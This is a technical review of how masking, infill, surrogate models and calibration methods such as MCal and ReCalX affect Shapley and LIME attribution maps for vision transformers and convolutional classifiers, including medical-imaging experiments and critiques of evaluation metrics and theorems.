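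The comparison covers three attribution methods (a sliding grey square, LIME and a variant of Fong and Vedaldi's method) on ResNet-50 classifiers for objects and for scenes. It keeps each method the same and changes only the replacement content. In one photograph, the probability of "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when LIME greyed out parts of the background but left the car visible.

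LIME made 100,000 partly greyed-out images from 200 photographs, and the ResNet assigned about 20.5% of them to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). When infill replaced the grey, the ResNet's predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes. A grey 53 × 53 square placed outside the object's bounding box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for infill in the same places.

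Infill also made the maps slightly better at locating objects. In Agarwal and Nguyen's tests, it reduced the error rate from 41.9% to 38.95% for the sliding square, from 28.05% to 26.55% for LIME, and from 24.4% to 24.03% for the variant of Fong and Vedaldi's method. LIME's maps also varied less between random samples with infill, but the grey version was often more stable on photographs of birds and medium-sized objects.

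Infill can also hide a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier recognised wolves by the snow around them. If the snow in a wolf photograph were removed and the gap filled by a model trained on the same data, that model would probably generate snow again. The classifier's output would then stay the same, and the snow would score near zero. In each of Agarwal and Nguyen's experiments, DeepFill had the same training data as the classifier, so the two models could easily share such associations. This error is worse for an auditor than a noisy map, because the map looks clean but omits the cue.

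Infill is also slow. DeepFill took 0.2 seconds per image on one GPU. Kernel SHAP needs more than 100,000 altered images to converge for a vision transformer, so infilling them at that speed would take over five hours for a single photograph.

### Weighted baselines, with one transformer among seven models

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, tested six convolutional networks and a ViT-B/16. They used six baselines (black, white, the photograph's median colour, the average colour of its corners and two random noise images) and weighted them separately for each photograph. To set a baseline's weight, they computed a map with it and masked the highest-scoring pixels until the model's output halved. The fewer pixels this took, the greater the weight. If it took 2,000 pixels for black and 6,000 for white, black would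 get three times the weight of white.

Compared with a plain average over the same baselines, this method improved the ViT's score in a deletion test, where lower is better, from 0.132 to 0.106. It also raised the overlap between the ViT's attribution map and the outline of the object from 0.387 to 0.409. For ResNet-101, the deletion score improved from 0.057 to 0.037 and the overlap from 0.391 to 0.463. The ViT had the smallest relative gain of the seven models on both measures.

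The deletion result is close to circular, because the method gives more weight to baselines whose maps do well in a small deletion test and is then evaluated with a larger deletion test. The overlap result avoids this problem but measures plausibility more than faithfulness. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that overlap isn't a direct measure of what the model uses, and that their method takes about 5.7 times as long as a plain average. The experiment shows that baselines aren't interchangeable for a given photograph. When the researchers discarded the baselines with very low weights, the average scores hardly changed.

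All six baselines are plain colours or noise, so any weighting of them still relies on unnatural images. A baseline could even receive a high weight because masking according to its map quickly disrupts the model's prediction.

### Fresco fragments and a generated surround

The most direct evidence on how a vision transformer uses generated content comes from archaeology. In *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification*, Miketek, Barchielli and colleagues (2026) trained ViT-B/16 models to recognise the style of a painting from an irregular fragment. A fragment doesn't fill a square image, so they tried three ways of handling the area around it. One model received the fragment with that area left empty, another couldn't attend to patches entirely outside the fragment, and a third received the fragment extended to a full square by the infill model LaMa.

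They then computed Shapley-style scores for regions of 100 test fragments and measured where the positive scores fell:

| Model | Inside the fragment | Edge of the fragment | Surround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty surround | 0.561 | 0.343 | 0.096 |
| Masked surround | 0.570 | 0.324 | 0.106 |
| Generated surround | 0.513 | 0.204 | 0.284 |

The surround received roughly three times as much of the attribution in the model trained on generated surrounds as in the other two models. That model was also the most accurate, at 63.6%, compared with 61.1% for the model trained on empty surrounds and 62.4% for the one trained on masked surrounds.

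The masked model can't attend to patches entirely outside the fragment, yet 0.106 of its attribution falls in the surround. Some of this may come from patches that straddle the edge or from scoring regions that don't follow it exactly. So the measurement probably has a background level of about 0.1, with the generated content adding about 0.18.

That part may well be faithful. LaMa continues the colours and textures of the fragment, so the surround also contains stylistic evidence, which a model trained on such images probably learns to use. The finding matters for removal because it shows that a transformer can use generated pixels as evidence. If infill replaces a removed patch with more of what its neighbours show, the prediction may persist because the model uses the infill as evidence.

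However, the experiment changed the model as well as the replacement. Miketek and colleagues compared three separately trained models, with one training run each, and tested them on fragments from only eight paintings. An ordinary classifier that had never processed LaMa's output might use it less.

### Different questions or a failing model

In a hypothetical example, a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph of a dog with a ball. Covering the ball with a black square lowers the probability to 0.50, while replacing it with infill lowers the probability only to 0.85. The ball therefore appears important on the map made with black squares and nearly irrelevant on the map made with infill.

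Perhaps both maps are right. The black square measures what happens if that part of the scene is dark, and infill measures what the ball adds to the information in the rest of the picture. Blur would measure what fine detail adds to coarse colour and shape. On this view, the maps differ because their users asked different questions, much as marginal and conditional values differ even for a perfectly behaved model.

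Alternatively, the model may have no sensible response to a black square, and 0.50 may be an accident of training. Zhang and colleagues treat such replacements as different definitions of absence, but they also warn that many of the resulting images are unlike those the model learned to respond to. A disagreement between maps can't show whether it comes from the different definitions or from the model's response to unfamiliar images, because either could cause it.

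Real photographs of the same dog, one with the ball in deep shadow and one with the ball gone, could separate these possibilities. If the model gave 0.50 for the shadow photograph and 0.85 for the one without the ball, it would be treating both replacements like the real scenes they imitate, and the two maps would be valid answers to different questions. If it gave 0.84 for the shadow photograph, most of the drop to 0.50 would be a reaction to the paint. Real shadows are never perfectly flat or square, so rendered scenes would allow a closer match.

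An easier clue to obtain is which classes gain the probability that "dog" loses. If only a ball is visible against a dark background, a model might reasonably be less sure which animal is playing with it. But it shouldn't predict a jigsaw puzzle, especially if it makes the same prediction for images of nails and freight cars. Agarwal and Nguyen's class counts therefore suggest that much of grey paint's effect on their ResNets was failure on out-of-distribution inputs. Sridhar and colleagues' brain scans showed that transformers can fail this way too. Blur seems instead to change what the map measures. A network that still gives the correct class a probability of 0.32 on a fully blurred photograph is evidently using coarse colour and shape, which a blur map leaves out by design.

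Retraining the model on images with black squares would be a less conclusive test. If those images keep their original labels, the model learns to treat a black square as missing content rather than something dark. The black map and the infill map would then probably become more similar even if the original model had been responding sensibly to darkness.

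## Training experiments: fine-tuning a model to accept missing patches

A vision transformer can learn to treat masked patches as missing content, so some researchers fine-tune a surrogate copy of the classifier on masked images and compute the attribution from that copy. Masked images are then no longer out-of-distribution for the copy, but the attribution explains the copy rather than the original classifier that people wanted to understand.

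### How to train a surrogate

Frye and colleagues described surrogates in their defence of conditional values, and Covert and colleagues adapted them to vision transformers. Each training step works like this:

1. Run the original classifier on a whole photograph and record its class probabilities.
2. Draw the number of patches to keep, from 0 to 196, with every number equally likely.
3. Choose that many patches at random.
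4. Run the surrogate on the same photograph, with attention to all other patches blocked.
5. Adjust the surrogate's weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

The quantity to minimise is the average, over photographs x and subsets s, of

D_KL( f(x) ‖ g(x_s) )

where f is the original model, g is the surrogate and x_s is the photograph with only the patches in s visible. The correct labels play no part in this, so the surrogate learns the original's mistakes along with its successes. Covert and colleagues trained their classifiers for 25 passes through the data and then fine-tuned the surrogates for 50.

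Drawing the number of patches first (step 2) makes light and heavy masking equally common. If a coin flip decided whether to keep each patch, the number kept would almost always be between 70 and 126. The surrogate would then almost never train on the nearly complete and nearly empty images used to compute Shapley values.

The masks are also random, so the shape of the gaps carries no information about the picture. Training therefore does not reward the surrogate for associating a bird-shaped gap with a bird.

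### Why the ideal surrogate predicts an average

Suppose several photographs share the same visible patches but differ elsewhere. The original classifier processes the whole photographs and may give each a different output. The surrogate receives the same visible patches every time, so it has to give one answer q for all of them. Its average loss is

E[ Σ f_y log f_y ] − Σ E[f_y] log q_y

where y runs over the classes and E averages over the matching photographs. The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is smallest when q equals E[f], the average of the original's outputs. The ideal surrogate therefore outputs the original's expected prediction given the visible patches, which is the conditional value function.

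For example, if three equally likely photographs match and the original gives "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the ideal surrogate outputs 0.7.

The order of the two models in the divergence matters too. If the original's outputs for two matching photographs are 0.99 and 0.50, the loss above trains the surrogate to output their average, 0.745. Swapping f and g would train it to output about 0.91, a kind of geometric mean, so it would no longer estimate the conditional value.

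Real photographs rarely match exactly, so the surrogate has to generalise from similar ones. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes surrogates as an implicit way to remove features, unlike generative models, which explicitly fill in the missing content. A surrogate needs only one run per subset and does not have to generate a realistic dog's face.

The averaging argument holds for each subset separately, so the choice of subset distribution doesn't change the optimum, as *FW-Shapley* (2025) notes for the same loss. This is true if every subset can occur and the network is flexible enough to give the ideal answer for each one. A real network makes errors, which are probably smallest for the kinds of subset that were most common in its training. *FastSHAP* (2021) therefore trains its surrogate mostly on the subsets that the next stage will use.

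### ViT Shapley

Even with a surrogate, Shapley values require a very large number of runs. Covert and colleagues' method, ViT Shapley, avoids this by training a second vision transformer, the explainer, to output all the scores at once. The value function is v(s) = g_y(x_s), the surrogate's probability for class y when only the patches in s are visible.

Nobody has the true Shapley values to train the explainer on. Covert and colleagues instead use a loss from *FastSHAP*, which relies on an older result that Shapley values are the best additive approximation to v under a particular weighting. The explainer minimises the average of

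( v(s) − v(none) − Σ φ(i) )²

where φ(i) is the score of patch i and the sum runs over the visible patches. The scores of all 196 patches must add up to v(all) − v(none). A subset of k patches is drawn with probability proportional to (k − 1)! × (196 − k − 1)!, which strongly favours nearly empty and nearly full images. About 17% of the draws have exactly one patch visible or exactly one missing.

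The three-patch dog photograph from the first section shows why this works. With three patches, all six subsets of one or two patches have equal weight. The Shapley values of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05 predict 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55 for the face alone, compared with 0.60 in the table. The mean squared error over the six subsets is 0.005, and no other scores with the same sum have a lower error.

Suppose the explainer outputs the leave-one-out scores of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. They add up to 0.70 instead of 0.80, so ViT Shapley would first add a third of the missing 0.10 to each. The corrected scores have the right sum, but their error is 0.009. Training to reduce this error would therefore move the explainer's scores towards the Shapley values, even though the explainer is never given those values.

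Covert and colleagues prove that a low loss guarantees accurate scores:

average error ≤ √( 2 × H × (L − L*) )

The error is the Euclidean distance between the explainer's scores and the exact Shapley values. L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss of the exact values (0.005 in the example) and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/195, or about 5.85. The proof uses the shape of the loss for one image, which is lowest at the exact values and curves upwards by at least a known amount in every direction. Scores with a loss close to the minimum must therefore be close to the exact values.

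The guarantee is loose in practice. If the loss were 0.01 above its minimum, the bound would be 0.34, or about 0.024 per patch if the error were spread evenly. By comparison, the average score is only about 0.005 when the scores total 0.9. Covert and colleagues say the bound is unsuitable for measuring accuracy, partly because L* is unknown. The bound still justifies the training method, since reducing the loss reduces the largest possible error.

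On 100 ImageNette photographs, ViT Shapley's scores for the correct class had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with those from Kernel SHAP run to convergence. Kernel SHAP needed about 120,000 runs of the model to match this accuracy, or about 40,000 with a sampling trick that pairs each subset of patches with its complement. Even with the trick, full convergence took between 30 minutes and two hours per image, while ViT Shapley takes about 10 milliseconds. Training the explainer beforehand took 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for the MURA X-rays, so the method makes most sense for someone with many images to explain.

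Both sets of scores in this comparison come from the surrogate, so the comparison and the theorem concern only how well the explainer approximates the surrogate's Shapley values, not the original classifier's.

### Deletion scores

Covert and colleagues compared ViT Shapley with other methods using the deletion test. The score is the average probability of the correct class during the test, so lower is better. One of the other methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

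| Method | ImageNette | MURA | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.917 | 0.694 | 0.653 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.573 | 0.505 |
| LRP | 0.779 | 0.551 | 0.466 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.307 | 0.388 |

The ImageNette scores are high because the images show large objects from only ten classes, which the surrogate can recognise from a few patches. ViT Shapley also did best on the insertion test for ImageNette and MURA, but by a smaller margin, and it tied with RISE on Pets.

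The comparison favours ViT Shapley in two ways. The test removes patches using the same surrogate that supplied ViT Shapley's training values. Leave-one-out and RISE also computed their scores by setting pixels to zero, whereas the test masks attention. Sturmfels and colleagues had found that a map does better when the test removes pixels the same way the map's method did, so part of the gap may reflect this mismatch.

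Covert and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on ImageNette with a separate evaluator, a model trained on the true labels with random masking. Removing ViT Shapley's top patches still lowered accuracy fastest, so the method's advantage does not depend on quirks of one surrogate. But a model trained on labels responds to any patches that reveal the class, so the result is weak evidence of which patches the original classifier used.

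The fully converged Kernel SHAP scores reached 0.589 on ImageNette, so a more accurate explainer would probably do better. The scores also vary between studies. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) reran ViT Shapley on ImageNette with a ViT-Base and measured a deletion score of 0.812, against 0.958 for a random order. ViT Shapley's lead over random was 0.146, compared with 0.260 in the original paper.

### Salvage: fitting probabilities instead of sums

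In *SALVAGE*, Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025) criticize ViT Shapley for treating changes in probability as if they added up, and for choosing masks at random, which wastes effort when only a few patches matter.

To illustrate the first weakness, suppose that either of two patches alone raises the probability of "dog" from 0.5 to 0.9. Adding both increases to 0.5 gives 1.3, which isn't a probability. Adding them on the log-odds scale gives a probability of about 0.99.

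Salvage gives each patch two values for every class, one for when the patch is visible and one for when it is hidden. For a masked image, the method adds up the value that applies to each patch and converts the class sums to probabilities with a softmax. Training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between these probabilities and the classifier's output for the same masked image. A patch's attribution is its visible value minus its hidden value.

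Salvage addresses the second weakness by using the explainer's current scores to choose masks. Half the masks tend to keep the highest-scoring patches, and the other half tend to keep the lowest-scoring ones. Naouar and colleagues found that this gives a better balance between images the classifier recognises and images it doesn't.

The method was tested on four datasets, including one of white blood cells. The scores below, in percentage points, are insertion minus deletion, so higher is better.

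| Dataset | RISE | ViT Shapley | Salvage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 22.9 | 40.3 | 51.3 |
| MURA | 56.5 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Pets | 63.7 | 61.1 | 68.5 |
| White blood cells | 20.7 | 57.4 | 69.7 |

Nearly all of Salvage's lead over ViT Shapley comes from the deletion test. On ImageNette, for example, Salvage's deletion score was 47.1 and ViT Shapley's was 58.4, while their insertion scores were almost equal. ViT Shapley seems to find enough of the object for the classifier to recognise it, but Salvage finds more of the other parts that would also be enough.

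When Naouar and colleagues tested the new loss without the guided masks, it beat squared error on three datasets but did slightly worse on MURA, where they suspect a scaling parameter needs adjusting. The guided masks clearly helped on ImageNette and MURA and made little difference on the other two.

Higher scores here don't mean more accurate Shapley values, because after the softmax the attributions are on a log-odds scale, and the guided masks no longer follow the Shapley weighting. Salvage starts from the Shapley formula but loses the exact guarantees that made Shapley values attractive, such as scores that add up to the change in probability.

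### Does the map describe the original model?

Covert and colleagues noticed that ViT Shapley often highlights backgrounds associated with the class, such as the sky around a parachute or the face of a man holding a fish. They conclude that the model is prone to such confounders. They may be right, but the surrogate could also have produced these results by itself.

Suppose the original classifier recognises parachutes only by their canopy. During fine-tuning, the surrogate often receives an image in which the canopy is hidden and the sky is visible. The original gave most of those photographs a high probability of "parachute", since it had access to the canopy, so the surrogate learns to predict "parachute" from the sky. With invented numbers, its outputs might be:

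| Visible | Surrogate's probability of "parachute" |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.10 |
| sky | 0.70 |
| canopy | 0.98 |
| both | 0.98 |

The sky's Shapley value is then half of 0.60, or 0.30, and the canopy's is 0.58. The sky gets about a third of the credit, even though the original model never used it.

Better training wouldn't fix this, because even an ideal surrogate would output 0.70. *FastSHAP*, like Frye and colleagues, counts it as an advantage that such scores reflect the information in each feature, but someone checking for shortcuts would wrongly conclude from them that the classifier relies on the sky. Running the original classifier on real photographs of parachutes lying on grass would be a better check and wouldn't require removing any patches.

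Training the surrogate on the original model's outputs instead of the labels ties the two models together. If the original classifies every husky in snow as a wolf, a good surrogate will too. When all patches are visible, the ideal surrogate's output is exactly the original's. However, the loss compares only outputs, so the surrogate can reach the same output by using different patches.

Published comparisons between surrogates and originals mostly concern accuracy. *Gnothi Seauton* reports the accuracy of the original on whole images and of a ViT Shapley surrogate on masked ones:

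| Dataset (ViT-Base) | Original, whole images | Surrogate, masked images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 99.44% | 99.39% |
| MURA | 81.86% | 82.33% |
| Pets | 94.69% | 94.69% |

Such close agreement suggests the masks were light, since heavy masking should remove some of the evidence. Equal accuracy is also weak evidence of similar behaviour. Two models that each correctly classify about 82% of X-rays as normal or abnormal could disagree on up to 36% of them. Even if they agreed on every image, their attributions could differ.

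A more direct test would compute attributions with both models using only lightly masked images, where both can be trusted. Covert and colleagues' original classifiers still gave sensible predictions with fewer than a quarter of the patches missing. If the surrogate gave more credit to the background than the original classifier did, the extra credit would come from the fine-tuning.

*Gnothi Seauton* raises the same objection under the name "Theseus's Paradox". Its proposed solution, AutoGnothi, leaves the original network's weights unchanged and trains two small side networks that take the output of each layer as input. One acts as the surrogate, and the other produces the scores. For a ViT-Base on ImageNette, the surrogate side network has 2.2 million trainable weights, compared with 85.8 million for a full surrogate.

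This guarantees that the classifier's own predictions don't change. But the side network minimises the same loss, so training still encourages it to use the sky. Freezing the original limits the surrogate to information that the original's layers encode, but doesn't guarantee that the original uses that information. Its layers may well encode the sky even if the final classification doesn't depend on it.

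### Explaining the model that people actually use

The objection is much weaker if the explained model is also the one in use. Developers can train the classifier itself with random masking from the start, using the true labels, instead of making a surrogate. By the same argument as before, its ideal output for a partial image is the true probability of each class given the visible patches. When Covert and colleagues trained an ImageNette classifier this way, ViT Shapley had a deletion score of 0.736, compared with 0.957 for a random order, and again did better than every other method they tested.

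Such a classifier learns to recognise a parachute photograph from the sky when the canopy is missing. A Shapley value of 0.30 for the sky would then correctly describe the deployed model's average behaviour on partial images. It still wouldn't show that the sky affects the prediction for the whole photograph. In the example, hiding the sky while the canopy is visible doesn't change the prediction.

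Naouar and colleagues propose using the explainer as the classifier. They point out that the two are separate models, so nothing guarantees that the explanations match the predictions, especially on unfamiliar kinds of images. Salvage can add up its visible values for all patches and use the sum as its prediction. Its accuracy was 98.88% on ImageNette and 93.61% on Pets, compared with 99.64% and 95.91% for the classifier. On MURA, the two models gave the same answer for about 90% of the X-rays.

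Naouar and colleagues overstate the result when they call it fully transparent. The scores add up to the prediction by construction, but the explainer is a transformer that processes the whole photograph before it scores any patch, so the score at the canopy's position may depend on the sky. The map shows how the model distributes its output over the image, but not which pixels produced each score.

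Some classifiers start from a backbone such as DINOv2, whose pretraining included masked patches. That pretraining replaces each hidden patch with a stand-in token, so the model still processes a full grid, which it doesn't when tokens are dropped. Naouar and colleagues used DINOv2 with registers and still fine-tuned their classifiers on masked images for 50 epochs, so their results don't establish whether the pretraining alone would have been enough. Developers could check this for any backbone by measuring how much its predictions change as patches are removed, before and after such fine-tuning.

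All of these methods need access to the model's internals, and all but AutoGnothi require training at least one full-size network. As Sridhar and colleagues point out, retraining is expensive, and it is impossible for someone who can only send images to a model and read its outputs.

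## Calibration experiments: correcting outputs without retraining the model

Someone who can't change a model's weights can still correct its outputs. If black patches shift a brain-scan classifier's predictions towards "healthy" by a predictable amount, a simple formula can reverse the shift before LIME or SHAP uses the predictions. Two recent methods, MCal and ReCalX, do this by adjusting the classifier's logits, the raw class scores that a softmax turns into probabilities.

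### MCal

Sridhar and colleagues correct the logits z of a masked image with an affine map:

R(z) = Wz + b

With m classes, W is an m × m matrix and b is a list of m numbers. The list b can lower the score for "healthy" by a fixed amount, while W can stretch the scores or mix them. Fitting the map takes three steps:

1. Run the classifier on a whole image and record its top class.
2. Paint some of the patches black, run the classifier again and record the logits.
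3. Adjust W and b so that the corrected logits give the recorded class a high probability.

This doesn't require true labels, because the target is the classifier's own prediction for the whole image. For a dataset of brain scans with four classes (three kinds of tumour and no tumour), W and b have only 20 numbers in total, compared with the classifier's 86 million weights. In timing tests, every fit took five seconds or less.

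Suppose a two-class model gives "tumor" a probability of 0.95 for a whole scan and 0.10 after black squares cover healthy tissue. If black squares usually lower the "tumor" logit by 3 relative to the "healthy" logit, MCal can add 3 back, which raises the probability to 0.69.

The drift usually depends on how much of the image is black, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate map for each masking rate. They fitted 16 maps, for rates from 0/16 to 15/16, and use the map for the nearest rate for each masked image.

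The loss in step 3 is convex, so it has no false minima where training could get stuck. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that training always converges to the best possible affine map, but no best map exists at a masking rate of zero. The target there is the top class of the same logits that the map receives, so multiplying those logits by an ever larger number keeps reducing the loss. The corrected confidence for a whole image therefore depends on when training stops. This matters for Shapley values because they add up to the output for the full image minus the output for the empty one.

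### Brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides

The measure of bias is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence between class frequencies:

bias = Σ q_c × log(q_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of whole images that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the same share for masked images. If a model predicts "tumor" for half of the whole scans but a fifth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.19.

Sridhar and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 models on brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and microscope images of breast tissue (BreakHis). The table gives the bias averaged over masking rates, so lower is better.

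| Method | Brain MRI | CheXpert | BreakHis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches, no correction | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Mean-colour patches | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Attention masking | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Retraining on masked images | 0.0007 | 0.0267 | 0.0219 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.116 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 | 0.0043 |

Attention masking reduced the bias by only 12% on the chest X-rays and 18% on the tissue images, and increased it by 19% on the brain scans. In a standard ViT, attention masking gives the same predictions as dropping tokens, and Jain and colleagues had found that dropping tokens avoids most of the bias on ImageNet. The medical results fit better with Covert and colleagues' finding that classifiers adapted to small datasets handle missing patches poorly. Brain scans may be especially hard for attention masking because their black borders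 make black patches fairly familiar to the model, while missing tokens are completely new to it.

Retraining did best on the brain scans, with a bias eleven times lower than MCal's, but the gap is small in practice. For two equally common classes, MCal's bias of 0.0074 corresponds to a 56:44 split of predictions on masked images, and the retrained model's 0.0007 to a 52:48 split. MCal's bias was a third of the retrained model's on the chest X-rays and a fifth on the tissue images.

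However, the comparison gives MCal an advantage. Sridhar and colleagues retrained one model for all masking rates, but gave MCal a separate map for each rate. During retraining, they hid each patch with a probability of one half, so most training images had roughly half their patches missing. When they used a single map for all rates, MCal typically did worse than retraining. A fairer test would make light and heavy masking equally common during retraining, as Covert and colleagues did for their surrogates.

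### What class frequencies leave out

Because the measure compares only class frequencies, a method that ignored the image and picked classes at random in the right proportions would have a bias of zero.

The measure can also penalise a model that behaves sensibly. Suppose 60% of scans show a tumour and nearly every patch is black. With almost no evidence left, the best guess for every scan is "tumor", so a sensible model would predict it 100% of the time instead of 60%. Its bias would be 0.51, far above any value in the table. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting top classes would fix this, because a sensible model would give "tumor" a probability of about 0.60 each time.

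Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same positive number, can't improve the score because it never changes the top class and so leaves the class frequencies the same. The small differences between the temperature-scaling row and the uncorrected row presumably come from different random masks. Attributions depend on how much the probabilities change, so these figures don't show that temperature scaling is useless for them.

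Accuracy is better evidence for MCal. On the brain scans, the corrected predictions were more accurate than the uncorrected ones at every masking rate. MCal therefore did more than rebalance the classes, and the masked logits still contained usable information about the correct class.

It is less clear that the heat maps improved. Sridhar and colleagues kept only the patches that LIME or SHAP scored highest, blacked out the rest and measured how far the output for the predicted class fell. It fell less with MCal, and they take this to mean the scores are more accurate. But they fitted MCal to recover the original prediction from masked images, so the output would probably fall less even if the patches were chosen at random. Testing the scores computed with and without MCal on the same model would show whether MCal improves the ranking of the patches or only makes the output less sensitive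 to masking.

They also did the reverse and blacked out the highest-scoring patches. The output again fell less with MCal, which they describe as greater robustness. In an ordinary deletion test, a smaller drop would count against the explanation.

### ReCalX

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) defines good outputs differently, in terms of calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar images, and the error carries over to attributions computed from their probabilities.

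Their method, ReCalX, is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each level of masking:

probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the top class has a probability of 0.88 at T = 1, 0.73 at T = 2 and 0.98 at T = 0.5. ReCalX divides masking into ten levels (0–10% of the image, 10–20% and so on) and chooses one temperature for each, making the true labels as probable as possible on masked validation images. The correction consists only of these ten temperatures. Unlike MCal, ReCalX needs labelled images, but a few hundred are enough.

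### Baseline bias, information and calibration error

Decker and colleagues define the predictive power of a set of patches S as the reduction in the model's average loss when S becomes visible in an otherwise masked image. The loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the true class. They prove that

predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error.

The baseline bias is the divergence between the true class frequencies and the model's output when everything is masked. The information term measures how much the model's output on S reveals about the true class. The calibration error is the average divergence between the true class probabilities, given that output, and the output itself.

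A made-up classifier shows how the three terms interact. Half of all scans contain a tumour, and the model gives "healthy" a probability of 0.80 when every patch is black. When a certain region is visible, the model gives "tumor" or "healthy" a probability of 0.99 equally often, and it is right 80% of the time in both cases. The terms are then

0.223 + 0.193 − 0.429 = −0.013.

The region raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, but its predictive power is slightly negative because the model is far too confident. A temperature of 3.3 lowers the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.80, which removes the calibration error without changing any diagnosis.

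If the model is perfectly calibrated for every set of visible patches, including the empty one, both error terms disappear and predictive power equals information. One temperature per level can't always calibrate the model this well. Suppose 70% of scans contain a tumour, but the model gives "healthy" the higher probability when the image is fully black. A very high temperature can bring the two classes to 50:50 but can't make "tumour" the more likely one, so a baseline bias of 0.08 remains. MCal could remove this bias by changing b.

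The result is also about averages over a dataset, while a heat map explains one image. Decker and colleagues prove a separate bound for single images.

### A bound that every pair of maps satisfies

Let φ be the attribution that a method computes for an image and φ* the one it would compute if the model were perfectly calibrated under masking. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

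(1/d) × Σ (φ(i) − φ*(i))² ≤ 2 × CE + √(8 × log(1/δ)).

CE is the largest calibration error over all sets of visible patches, and d is the number of patches. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the square root is about 4.9.

A Shapley value for a class probability is an average of changes in that probability, so it lies between −1 and 1. Two such values can differ by at most 2, so the mean squared difference between two maps can't exceed 4. This bound holds for any two maps, even if one comes from a badly calibrated model and the other is drawn at random. Reducing CE to zero wouldn't help, since the 4.9 would remain.

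The right-hand side can fall below 4 only at confidence levels below about 86%. Even then, the bound is far too loose to be useful, because a typical patch score is only about 0.005, so even large relative errors produce a tiny mean squared difference. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect that better calibration will improve heat maps, and the case for ReCalX has to rest on experiments.

### Calibration on ImageNet

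Decker and colleagues fitted each temperature on 2,000 masked images (ten masks for each of 200 photographs) and tested on at least 5,000 others. The table shows each model's largest calibration error across the masking levels when masked pixels are set to zero. "One temperature" means ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on whole images. SigLIP, one of the models, classifies an image by matching it with text descriptions.

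| Model | No correction | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

The ViT was better calibrated than the two convolutional networks, but its error was still large. For three of the four models, blurring caused much smaller errors than zeroing pixels, and the ViT's maximum error fell to 0.037. ResNet-50's maximum error hardly changed, at 0.416.

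Ordinary temperature scaling made the ViT's calibration worse, possibly because the ViT is underconfident on whole photographs and overconfident on masked ones, so a temperature that corrects the first problem aggravates the second. The right correction also changes with the amount of masking. For most image models, calibration error tended to grow as more pixels were masked, but ResNet-50's was highest at low levels of masking.

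ReCalX cut the ViT's maximum calibration error by 97%. This shows that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy more closely, but not that its predictions improved. A model that gave each of 1,000 equally common classes a probability of 0.1% for every image would have no calibration error, but its outputs would contain no information about the images. ReCalX uses temperature scaling, which can't change accuracy, so the ResNet-50 that did no better than chance in Naseer and colleagues' masking test would be just as inaccurate afterward.

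Decker and colleagues made tiny changes to 200 photographs and measured how much the attribution maps changed. With zeroed pixels, ReCalX reduced the ViT's average sensitivity from 1.50 to 1.16 for LIME and from 1.40 to 1.28 for Kernel SHAP. The maps became more stable, which is desirable but doesn't show that they are correct.

*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), an earlier paper on the method, compares the maps with the areas that people consider important. For the ViT's Shapley values, the rank correlation rose from 0.126 to 0.172, and the share of positive scores inside the box around the object rose from 33.5% to 34.9%. The gains are small, and both metrics measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

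The most direct evidence of faithfulness comes from tabular data. In one test, Decker and colleagues deleted the three highest-ranked features from an electricity-price dataset and retrained the model. The loss rose by 33% when they used ReCalX's ranking and by 24% when they used the original ranking. They did not run this test on images.

### How far each correction departs from the original model

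In the earlier two-class example, masking lowered the probability of "tumor" from 0.95 to 0.10. ReCalX adjusts the model's confidence but can't change the predicted class from "healthy" to "tumor". With a temperature of 3, it would raise the probability of "tumor" to 0.32, and no temperature could raise it above 0.50. MCal can change the predicted class, and it raised the probability to 0.69.

If black paint caused the wrong answer, covering irrelevant tissue would still appear to remove evidence for a tumour after ReCalX, though less strongly. MCal can correct this error, but it may overcorrect. If covering the tumour produces the same logits as covering healthy tissue, MCal must produce the same corrected output for both images. It would then output 0.69 even for the scan whose tumour is hidden, and the explanation would understate the tumour's importance.

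Decker and colleagues want a correction to be information-preserving, meaning that the corrected output contains as much information about the true class as the original did. They argue that this keeps the explanation consistent with the original model. The condition isn't enough to ensure that, because it would also allow swapping "tumor" and "healthy" in every output, which anyone who knew about the swap could reverse. ReCalX stays consistent with the original model because temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order.

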